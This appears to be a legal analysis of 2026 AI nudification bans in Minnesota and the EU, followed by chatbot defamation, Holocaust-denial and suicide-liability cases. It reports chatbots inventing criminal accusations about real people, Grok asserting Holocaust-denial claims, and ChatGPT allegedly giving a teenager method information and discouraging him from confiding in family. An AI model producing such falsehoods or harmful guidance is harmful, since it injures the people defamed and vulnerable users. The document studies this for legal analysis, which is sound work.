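In 2026 Minnesota and the European Union each banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. The two laws have the same aim but use different means, so they show how the American and European free speech tests each treat a ban on one kind of output.

Neither side in the American litigation disputes the harm. Three women told a Minnesota House committee in February that a man they had trusted had made sexual images of them and of dozens of others, in one case from a family photograph on a private Facebook account. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts their testimony. It also cites an estimate that people used Grok, a new image-editing tool that Elon Musk's company xAI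 offers on the social network X, to make 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children.

### Two bans, two texts

Minnesota's HF 1606 took effect on 1 August, after legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies to anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service. They must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" the service to nudify an image, or nudify one on the user's behalf. To nudify means to alter or generate an image to show "an intimate part not depicted in an original unaltered image" of an identifiable person. The result must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the intimate part is that person's. The act exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so a person may still do the work by hand in Photoshop.

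*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the EU's ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, the short list of forbidden practices, with effect from 2 December 2026. It forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The ban also covers video and audio of sexual activity, and a parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

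A further paragraph narrows the ban. A provider breaks it if its system is intended to produce such images. A provider of any other system breaks it only if the images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so a teenager who uses a tool at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is subject to national criminal law instead.

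| | HF 1606 | Article 5 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the person shown | Makes no difference | Makes the image lawful |
| Body parts | Genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, breast | Genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts |
| Tool with good safeguards that sometimes fail | Each failure is a violation | No violation |
| Maximum sanction | $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small firms) |
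| Claims by victims | Up to three times their loss, plus punitive damages | Left to national law |

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), it called the act an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". The US Justice Department took the company's side, All Rise News reported, and two civil liberties groups, FIRE and the ACLU of Minnesota, thought some of the wording went too far. The ACLU's Minnesota branch had supported the bill in February.

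A person who challenges a law must normally show that it is unconstitutional as the state applies it to her. In a free speech case, the American doctrine of overbreadth lets her instead challenge the whole law because it forbids too much protected speech by other people, even if the state could lawfully punish her own. Judges allow this because people who fear a penalty tend to stay silent rather than sue. The court interprets the law, determines which situations it covers, and decides in which of them it would violate the First Amendment. It strikes the law down only if those situations are substantial in relation to the law's "plainly legitimate sweep".

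*Stevens* shows how a law can fail this test. Congress had banned the sale of videos of animal cruelty, mainly to stop a trade in films of small animals being crushed, but the wording also covered hunting videos. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the justices refused to uphold the law because of that promise. *Moody* later made overbreadth challenges harder to win, because it requires a court to examine all of a law's applications before comparing the unconstitutional ones with the rest.

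xAI has little evidence to offer on that comparison. Its complaint reports 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases, and 244 arrests, all in 2026. It gives no count of the lawful images that the act would stop.

The state also argued that xAI cannot assert its users' rights the way Character Technologies did in *Garcia*, because xAI forbids nudification and has sued users who attempted it. That argument is good when the users want to undress strangers, but it is weak if xAI blocks a user's lawful swimwear picture for fear of a penalty, because she and the company would both want the law struck down.

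Judge Donovan Frank of the federal district court left these questions undecided when he refused xAI a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. The injunction would have stopped enforcement until the end of the case, and to get it xAI had to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Frank reasoned that xAI would have sued sooner if it had feared such harm, since the governor had signed the bill on 7 May. He added that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later.

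Frank had a recent precedent from the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court above him, which in February had refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). xAI had waited less than three months. The company appealed on the day of Frank's ruling, and he then declined to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller (2026), *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

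On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the law itself, in a single sentence without reasons. Judges consider who is likely to win when they grant such an order, so xAI has some ground for optimism. But they also weigh irreparable harm and the public interest, and they may have disagreed with Frank about the delay. The order does not decide whether HF 1606 violates the First Amendment. It may not protect other companies either, since the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 31 July records that xAI had asked for a bar on enforcement against itself.

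### Four images, two tests

An American judge who reaches the merits must first decide whether HF 1606 regulates speech or conduct. Minnesota's lawyers say that it regulates a tool and therefore conduct. They cite a comparison from *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court said that selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops is not expression merely because people read books. The comparison does not fit well, because a lock pick works the same way whatever the books contain, whereas HF 1606 covers an image generator only because of what its pictures show.

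An official has to look at the picture to know whether the law applies, which under *Reed* usually makes a rule content-based. The state's best reply is *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted that a rule can be content-neutral even if an official must read a sign to apply it. But the Austin rule depended on the sign's location rather than its subject. Strict scrutiny is the more likely test after *Chiles*, in which the justices refused to let Colorado relabel speech as treatment.

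A European judge would test Article 5 against the Charter. The ban has a basis in law, and it protects dignity and private life, which the Charter guarantees. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles, the legislators called the ban proportionate and "closely tailored". The Court of Justice has to reach its own view, and whether the ban is necessary will depend on the kind of image.

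HF 1606 forbids an image generator to make a nude picture of an adult even when she asks for one of herself. The First Amendment protects nude images of adults unless they are obscene, and the privacy harm that justifies the law is absent here. Minnesota answers that she can take a nude photograph instead. That might be enough under intermediate scrutiny, where a judge may ask whether the speaker has other ways to say the same thing. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to show that it cannot stop non-consensual images without banning consensual ones. It could point out that a service has trouble telling who has consented, and that in one study fewer than half of nudification apps asked. But an exception for proven consent is an obvious, less restrictive rule, so the state would probably lose on this image.

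Article 5 contains that exception. A service built to make intimate images must be able to reliably collect and prove consent, and must handle that data under EU privacy law. The burden on the woman's expression is light, so the ban is easy to justify. A general-purpose image generator may still refuse her request, because refusing all such requests is cheaper than checking consent.

xAI's lawyers gave the example of a user who turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman. Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes the breast "of a human being", so a man's chest may count. The state replied that the act "fully exempts parody and satire", because nobody takes a parody for fact. But a viewer may know that the scene is invented and still believe that the chest is the politician's, and only the second belief matters under the act. If a court applied HF 1606 to the picture, the law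 would fail strict scrutiny, because mockery of politicians is core protected speech under the First Amendment.

The EU's ban allows the picture of the shirtless strongman, since the only bare chests it covers are women's. It does cover a photorealistic picture of a minister fully naked on a parade ground, even if the scene is absurd, because the recital judges realism by the person's face, voice or body, "regardless of the realism of the context". The recital excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies, but Article 5 makes no exception for satire.

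The European Court of Human Rights has protected such satire. *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) concerned a painting that showed politicians, a cardinal and Mother Teresa naked in sexual positions, with painted bodies and heads cut from newspapers. One politician sued, and Austrian courts barred the gallery from showing it. The Strasbourg court held by four votes to three that this violated freedom of expression, partly because the figures were plainly caricatures, which a photorealistic image would not be. Satire gives challengers their strongest argument against Article 5, but the article would probably survive because satirists could still use drawing, collage and words.

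Medical images are easier to decide under both tests but more of a problem for Minnesota's drafters. An app might use a photograph of a patient in a gown to show her how her breast will look after reconstruction. Because the picture is realistic, she is identifiable, and the original showed no intimate part, HF 1606 forbids the app unless the surgeon's own skill shapes the result. No attorney general would want to bring that case, but under *Stevens* a court cannot uphold the law by trusting the state to enforce it sensibly. A surgeon who sued over this use would probably win. The example helps xAI less in its challenge to the whole law, because medical simulations are few compared with the abusive images that the state may ban.

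The EU's recital lists medical simulations and mammograms as lawful when the patient consents. It also permits doctors to generate such images in an emergency when the patient cannot consent. The emergency exception appears only in the recital, and the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital cannot justify departing from a law's wording. So a hospital's lawyer should also rely on the clause that punishes deployers only for acting with a forbidden purpose.

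### A filter that fails once in 100,000

The case that matters most to large companies is a general-purpose image generator with an imperfect filter. Suppose users send it 2 million requests for banned pictures, and the filter stops all but one in 100,000. Under HF 1606, the 20 failures are 20 violations. At $500,000 each, the maximum penalty is $10 million, not counting any damages claimed by the people in the pictures. That is $5 per request, including the 1,999,980 requests the filter blocked. To reduce the maximum penalty to one cent per request, the company would need a filter that failed no more than once in 50 million attempts. A court can impose less than the maximum, but a company cannot count on a lower penalty.

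HF 1606 has no defence for a company that took every reasonable precaution. A state court might interpret "allow" as requiring knowledge, but that word does not appear in the separate ban on nudifying an image for a user, which is what Grok does when it answers such a prompt. Minnesota's lawyers did not deny that liability is strict, but replied that xAI evidently knows how to find and count illegal uses of its own product.

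A cautious company would refuse anything close to what the law bans, such as swimwear, breastfeeding or life drawing, or switch the feature off. The Supreme Court objected to this kind of self-censorship in *Smith v. California*, the bookseller case. *Smith* does not settle the matter, because it concerned a criminal penalty and Minnesota's is civil. But the Court applied similar reasoning to civil claims in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), when it held that states may not make publishers liable for defamation without fault.

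Under the EU's safeguards clause, the test is whether the system was reasonably safe, not simply whether a banned picture appeared. The provider must show adequate safeguards if the outcome is reproducible, as it would be if the 20 pictures came from one phrase that users had shared online. The outcome would hardly be reproducible if they came from 20 odd prompts that seldom work twice. The recital's examples of safeguards are cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. Such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider that learns of a way round them must correct the problem.

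A company that repairs its filter promptly therefore owes nothing for the 20 pictures, but one that ignores reports risks a far larger penalty than in Minnesota. The 7% limit exceeds €35 million once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined €350 million. Grok is built into X, which the EU has designated as a very large online platform, so the European Commission's AI Office would handle the case. The office must send a company preliminary findings before fining it, and may accept binding promises instead of imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

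The clause also improves the ban's chances in a European court. Alexy's weight formula divides the seriousness of the interference with expression by the seriousness of the harm the rule prevents, and a rule fails if the result, W, is above 1. Strict liability would make a provider block many lawful images, so a judge might call the interference serious (4). The harm on the other side is only what a safeguards rule would fail to prevent. If that is moderate (2), W is 2 and strict liability fails. With the safeguards clause, the interference drops to moderate (2). The comparison is now with having no rule for general-purpose systems, which would allow serious harm (4), so W is 0.5 and the ban stands. But a judge might grade the harm that safeguards fail to prevent at 4, because each of the 20 people in the pictures suffers a serious injury, even if the total is moderate. W is then 1, a tie,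 which the legislature wins. An EU law without the clause would therefore be vulnerable, but a court might still uphold it.

In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), a comparable case, the EU Court of Justice upheld a copyright rule that in effect makes large platforms filter uploads, because the same law prohibited platforms from blocking lawful uploads. Article 5 has no matching duty to allow lawful images. A provider that refuses every beach photograph complies with Article 5, and a user who wants to complain has to rely on other rules.

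The clause matters especially for open models, which anyone can download and run. In April, while the ban was still a proposal, AlgorithmWatch (2026) urged legislators to limit it to systems without adequate safeguards or correction, warning of side effects for open-source AI. The final text largely follows that advice. The original provider is not in breach if users must make significant technical modifications to get banned images, and the corrections expected of a provider depend on how it released the system. Minnesota's act counts downloads as well as uses, and has no comparable allowance for a developer who cannot repair a copy on someone else's computer. Such a developer could argue that it no longer "controls" the software, but it may still own it.

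### Drafting an American ban that could survive

Minnesota already has a law that shows how to pass strict scrutiny. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the state's Supreme Court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent because it satisfied strict scrutiny, though the attorney general's lawyers cite the case as proof that such images are unprotected. The law punishes people who intentionally share images when they know, or should know, that the person shown has not agreed. It exempts medical treatment and matters of public interest, among other things. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny and upheld the conviction, under a related ban, of a man who had pasted a girl's face onto a picture of adults having sex.

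A revised HF 1606 could make consent a defence, use the EU's shorter list of body parts, and exempt medical images. These changes would exclude most of xAI's examples while still covering every image the witnesses described. To protect satire, the drafter could follow *Casillas* and exempt matters of public interest, though that would leave politicians with less protection than anyone else.

The drafter should also distinguish purpose-built apps from general-purpose systems. Minnesota relied on *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court allowed copyright owners to sue distributors of file-sharing software because there was evidence that the distributors had promoted infringement. The Court kept the rule from *Sony v. Universal* (1984) that selling a product with substantial lawful uses is not enough for liability. By analogy, a state has a strong case against an app that advertises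 "Undress Any Girl You Want", a slogan that an anti-violence group quoted to the legislature. For a general-purpose image generator, the law should require fault, such as knowing of a working method for making these images and failing to take reasonable steps against it. "Reasonable steps" may be too vague for a penalty of $500,000, so the legislature should list measures that protect a company that adopts them.

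Even a carefully drafted ban must justify acting before anyone shares the image. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 already punishes people who knowingly publish such images and makes platforms remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. xAI calls laws of this kind a less restrictive alternative. Minnesota answers that more than half of victims do not know who made the images, that some images are stored where police cannot reach them, and that the injury occurs when the tool delivers the image to the user. The first two points are evidence that removal laws are not enough, and a legislature can strengthen that evidence with better data. The third is harder to defend when the user never shows the image to anyone, because in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Court refused to let a state punish a man for having obscene films in his home. A state can reply that *Stanley* protected the viewer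 in his home, not a company that makes the images for him.

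## False, hateful and dangerous answers

A ban on nudification tools prohibits a specific kind of output in advance. Most disputes over chatbots start after an answer has hurt someone, and judges settle them under law much older than AI. Who can go to court depends on the kind of answer. A person can sue over an answer that defames them, a prosecutor in much of Europe can act on Holocaust denial, and a bereaved family may sue over the conversations that came before a death.

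### False statements about a person

Under American defamation law, public officials have had to prove actual malice since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and courts later extended the rule to all public figures. They must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private people usually have to show only negligence. A model has no state of mind that a jury could examine, so The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, applies the actual malice test to the company that runs it.

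Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely accused him of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on the group's board, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the group, and he worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds. First, a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because he had seen repeated warnings and knew that the model's data ended before the lawsuit began. Second, Walters had not shown what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert on the company's efforts to reduce errors. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss.

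The judge refused to treat releasing a fallible model as negligence in itself, because a developer would then be liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, such lawsuits will fail. It adds that OpenAI is so large that it practically sets the industry standard a court would use to judge whether it had been careful. But the case was too weak to settle much, because the only person who read the answer did not believe it.

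Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has a stronger case. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July to dismiss his claim. He lists 22 false statements that Google's AI made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. He had complained to Google on X in 2023 and 2024, and its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Judge Meghan Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the statements and reached the people responsible, who might have failed to act when they could have. If Starbuck proves this, he may be able to show actual malice.

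Some of his other evidence looks much weaker. He says Google's AI "admitted" that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had engineered it to harm people whose politics they disliked. A chatbot ordinarily has no access to such records and can make up a confession. Adams accepted the claims for now because a Delaware plaintiff need only show that success is possible, a lower standard than in federal court. She also declined to consider Google's warnings until there is evidence of which users saw them. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood but dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

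Two other suits concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. James Keene, a former FBI operative, says that they described him as serving a life sentence. In January Google told the court that its warnings would stop ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September, and on 14 October Keene filed an amended complaint alleging that the errors had continued (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026)). Unlike Walters, the Minnesota solar contractor Wolf River Electric says that it lost business, because customers cancelled contracts after reading the false claim that the state had sued it (PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*).

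In Germany, someone injured by a false statement can obtain a court order against it without proving that the speaker was at fault, and the speaker must support a damaging claim of fact. On 6 August 2025 Grok posted on X that Campact, a campaigning association, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court, gave xAI a chance to reply, received no evidence from it, and issued an interim order without a hearing 48 days after the post. xAI risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. The judges held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on its account. They did not excuse xAI because a machine had written the statements, since Grok describes its answers as based on facts and this makes users more likely to believe them.

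The order is provisional. heise's *LG Hamburg* noted at the time that xAI could still contest it and that only the main proceedings could set a precedent. The published text does not record whether the order has become final.

Munich Regional Court I (2026) explained its reasons more fully on 28 May, when it granted an interim order to a publishing house and its subsidiary. Google had suggested searching for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", and that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described dishonest subscription schemes. The linked pages did not connect the publisher with the companies the overview tied it to, so the court treated the text as Google's own statement. It distinguished the 2013 autocomplete case, in which Google had to act only after learning of a violation, because an autocomplete suggestion is a question and the overview had given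 an answer.

Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court compared them to people who read only a newspaper's front page, whom German law protects against headlines that are misleading on their own. It said the overviews would be of little use if readers had to check every link. It was also concerned about a gap in protection, because the publisher could not sue the linked websites for an accusation they had not made. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as far from ordinary. Google plans to appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

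The same warning helped OpenAI in Georgia but not Google in Munich. The facts explain part of the difference, because Riehl, the only reader in the Georgia case, was unusually well informed. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects warnings to carry less legal weight as people come to trust AI more. She also doubts that Walters would have won in England, where a claimant must prove serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when the only reader did not believe the accusation.

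Individuals in Europe can also use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected or erased. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. The complaint is free, and Holmen doesn't have to show that anyone believed the story. The regulator can order changes and fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so companies have no such right, as the Munich publisher learned.

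A provider that loses a case in Germany must change its product's output. Blocking one sentence is not enough, because the courts extend an order to statements with the same core meaning. The provider can correct the sources the model draws on, check answers against those sources, or filter answers about the claimant. The crudest method is to block the claimant's name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false answer. Blocking a name protects the claimant but also hides true information about him and everyone who shares his name.

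Even after finding defamation, American courts usually award money and rarely order the speaker to stay silent. But each complaint makes it harder for a company to deny later that it knew about the problem. A provider with American users therefore needs a system that sends complaints to someone who can fix the model, and a record of what that person did.

### Hate speech and Holocaust denial

No American prosecutor can charge a company because its chatbot denies the Holocaust. Denial is false, but it is also a viewpoint, and the First Amendment protects it unless it falls into an unprotected category such as true threats. When Grok praised Hitler in posts on X in July 2025, xAI deleted them voluntarily. The First Amendment's protection of chatbots depends on whether courts treat a model's output as speech, which remains unsettled.

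European states can and do punish such speech. An EU decision of 2008 requires members to criminalise public incitement to hatred or violence against racial and religious groups. It also covers public denial of the Holocaust, at least where the denial is likely to incite hatred or violence. France had already made denial a crime in 1990, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. French courts convicted Roger Garaudy under this law.

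In November 2025, Grok replied in French to a post on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard argument of Holocaust deniers. Two French human rights groups filed complaints, and the Paris prosecutor added Grok's statements to an inquiry into X that had begun in July. On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices. The prosecutor also summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for interviews in April. The suspected offences included denying crimes against humanity and spreading sexual deepfakes. X denied wrongdoing, and nobody had been charged at that point. The European Commission opened its own investigation of X over Grok early in 2026. ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing* (2026) describes that investigation as concerning systemic risks, which the DSA covers.

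A French prosecutor first has to identify a person to charge, because French press law generally rules out charging the company itself with this offence. The publication's director is responsible if the message was fixed before the public saw it. Otherwise the author is responsible, or the producer of the service if there is no author. Nobody at xAI read Grok's reply before it appeared, and the law's drafters did not have a machine author in mind. The offence also requires publication. Grok's replies on X were public, but the same words in a private conversation with one user would probably fall outside the law.

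The Strasbourg court would then test any conviction. It relied on Article 17 in *Garaudy*, but that article fits a man who wrote a book of denial better than a manager whose software produced denial he had not asked for, so judges would probably apply the ordinary test of necessity. In *Perinçek*, the politician won because his words did not call for hatred and Switzerland had no close historical link to the events he denied. But the court accepted that states which lived through the Nazi horrors have a special reason to punish Holocaust denial, which it presumes to incite hatred. France would therefore have a strong case on the content of Grok's reply.

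The provider would have a weaker case on fault. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a politician who had left other people's hateful comments on his Facebook page. The judges gave weight to his decision to make the page public and his failure to monitor it. By analogy, a provider that ignored reports of denial would have a weak defence. One that removed the posts within hours and corrected the model could argue that a conviction served no pressing need.

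A provider therefore has to remove such posts quickly and train or filter the model so that it does not assert the denier's claims as its own, but it does not have to refuse the subject. In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), the Court protected a journalist who had broadcast an interview with young racists to expose their views. A model that explains to a pupil what deniers claim and why the claims are false is much closer to Jersild than to Garaudy.

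### Answers linked to suicide and violence

Tone (2026) cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life. They say ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Law360 reported that OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in the widow's suit over the Florida State University shooting, and that she responds that it cannot protect the company's conduct. Navaroli (2026) wrote in July in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* that the case was still at an early stage.

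The incitement test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) offers these families little help, because it requires speech directed at producing imminent lawless action. A gunman who consults a chatbot over weeks is not about to act at once, and the developer did not direct him to shoot anyone. Plaintiffs have a better chance with the rule that the First Amendment does not protect speech integral to a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a murder manual. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, and an AI company is unlikely to concede that.

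William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. In his case, the Minnesota Supreme Court in 2014 struck down the part of the state's law that banned "encouraging" or "advising" suicide, but kept the ban on assisting it, which can include giving instructions to a particular person. By that reasoning, general discussion of suicide is protected, but detailed instructions to one distressed user may not be.

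Most families rely instead on product liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. Tone, who works for FIRE, thinks the theory does not fit. His main example is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people who trusted a mushroom encyclopaedia ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability covered the book's paper and binding but not its ideas. Other judges have rejected claims from plaintiffs who blamed suicides on *Dungeons & Dragons*, an Ozzy Osbourne song and a Netflix series. In the Netflix case, the family blamed the recommendation algorithm, and the judge replied that "Without the content, there would be no claim."

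Lyons (2026) applies the same reasoning to chatbots in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*. He thinks Megan Garcia's claim against Character Technologies should have faced strict scrutiny because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said.

The comparison with books is incomplete because a chatbot writes for one person, may remember what he has told it, and may run alongside software that detects a crisis. The publisher of the encyclopaedia sold the same text to everyone and knew nothing about the two foragers. Tone accepts that a psychiatrist owes patients a duty of care, but he compares a chatbot to a stranger, whom an adult is free to ignore. That comparison is fair for a question about a leaking roof but poor for a companion that a teenager has consulted every night for months, particularly if the company encouraged him to trust it.

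The strongest claims will therefore be those that a judge can decide without objecting to an idea, such as a claim that a company failed to check a user's age. Another is that the company failed to act after its own software flagged danger hundreds of times, although the company will reply that the flags depended on the words. Claims of aiding and abetting are harder to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that failing to remove a terrorist group's accounts did not by itself make a platform liable for the group's attack.

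If a family won, the company would have to pay damages, and the threat of more verdicts would push it to change the model. The Raines have also asked the court to order specific changes, including age verification and requiring the model to refuse questions about suicide methods, with no way for users to bypass the refusal. An order to verify ages might pass intermediate scrutiny after *Paxton*, at least for minors, but one that forbids answers on a subject would restrict speech based on its content, so the court would have to apply strict scrutiny. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 without waiting for a ruling.

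European law is not settled on this point. A new EU directive on product liability applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software and allows compensation for death and medically recognised psychological harm without proof of fault. But one of its recitals excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice decided a case much like *Winter*. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so was injured. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is information, like the horseradish column, or a malfunction of the software. Either way, they would still weigh the provider's freedom of expression against the user's life and health,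 and the provider would not benefit from strict scrutiny.

### Whether Section 230 protects the provider

American platforms rarely need a First Amendment defense, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars claims that treat them as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the content. Volokh and his fellow law professor Jane Bambauer conclude in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

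Spill's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI* argues that a company whose program turns harmless text into an accusation has contributed materially to what makes it unlawful. In an ordinary Section 230 case, the victim can at least in theory sue the person who wrote the post, but there is no such person when a model invents the accusation. The Munich judges used almost the same reasoning to refuse Google the DSA's exemption for companies that merely host other people's content.

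Section 230 may still protect a chatbot that accurately quotes a defamatory web page, because the accusation then comes from someone else. Whether it protects a summary may depend on whether the model added the harmful part. Google moved to dismiss Starbuck's suit on other grounds, namely publication, damages and actual malice.

### Official pressure on political answers

American law protects much AI output from bans, but officials can still influence a model by buying it or by threatening its maker.

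The July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The neutrality principle forbids vendors to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay to replace its model. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the requirements into their contracts.

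The order would violate the First Amendment if it applied to every chatbot, because it singles out a viewpoint and leaves officials to decide what is true. As a customer, the government may specify what the tools it buys should do, but *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) limits that power. Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and the Supreme Court struck down the condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the programme. Agencies may therefore set terms for the model that civil servants use, but they may not make a contract depend on how the vendor's public chatbot discusses race. If the vendor sells the same model to everyone, however, the government's terms may still affect what the public chatbot says.

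Officials can also put informal pressure on AI companies without a contract. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. According to FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, he presented the ranking as a possible misrepresentation to consumers and called it "objectively" wrong. He never sued. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and a state that tried to punish one would almost certainly lose in court.

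Officials may express their own views by criticising a company and trying to persuade it, but they may not coerce it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a suit against a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the gun group. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would take the official's words as a threat, considering factors such as the official's power over the company and whether the message mentioned consequences. Bailey had the power to investigate and said he might use it, so OpenAI would have had a good case.

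A ChatGPT user would probably lack standing to sue officials who pressed OpenAI to change the chatbot's answers. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case that Andrew Bailey pursued against the Biden administration as Missouri's attorney general, the Supreme Court ruled that people who said officials had pressed social networks to remove their posts lacked standing. They could not show that the officials, rather than the networks' own policies, had caused the removals or would cause more. Someone who notices that a chatbot now ranks presidents differently faces the same difficulty. Only the company knows why the answer changed, and it may prefer to make the change quietly rather than sue an official who can investigate it.

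## Duties to reduce disinformation

Governments can also try to reduce falsehoods with three kinds of law. The first bans false content or requires companies to remove it. The second requires a company to assess and reduce the risk that its service will spread falsehoods. The third makes a company report what it did, without requiring any particular result. The EU imposes risk and reporting duties on the largest online services, and its judges have upheld a ban on a broadcaster. American judges have blocked state laws of all three kinds.

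Disinformation, strictly defined, is false content that someone spreads to deceive people. A chatbot that invents a polling date has no intent to deceive, and that lack of intent matters more in an American court than in a European one.

### Lies in American law

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving military decorations. Prosecutors had charged Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board who had never served in the military, after he told a public meeting in 2007 that he was a retired marine who held the Congressional Medal of Honor.

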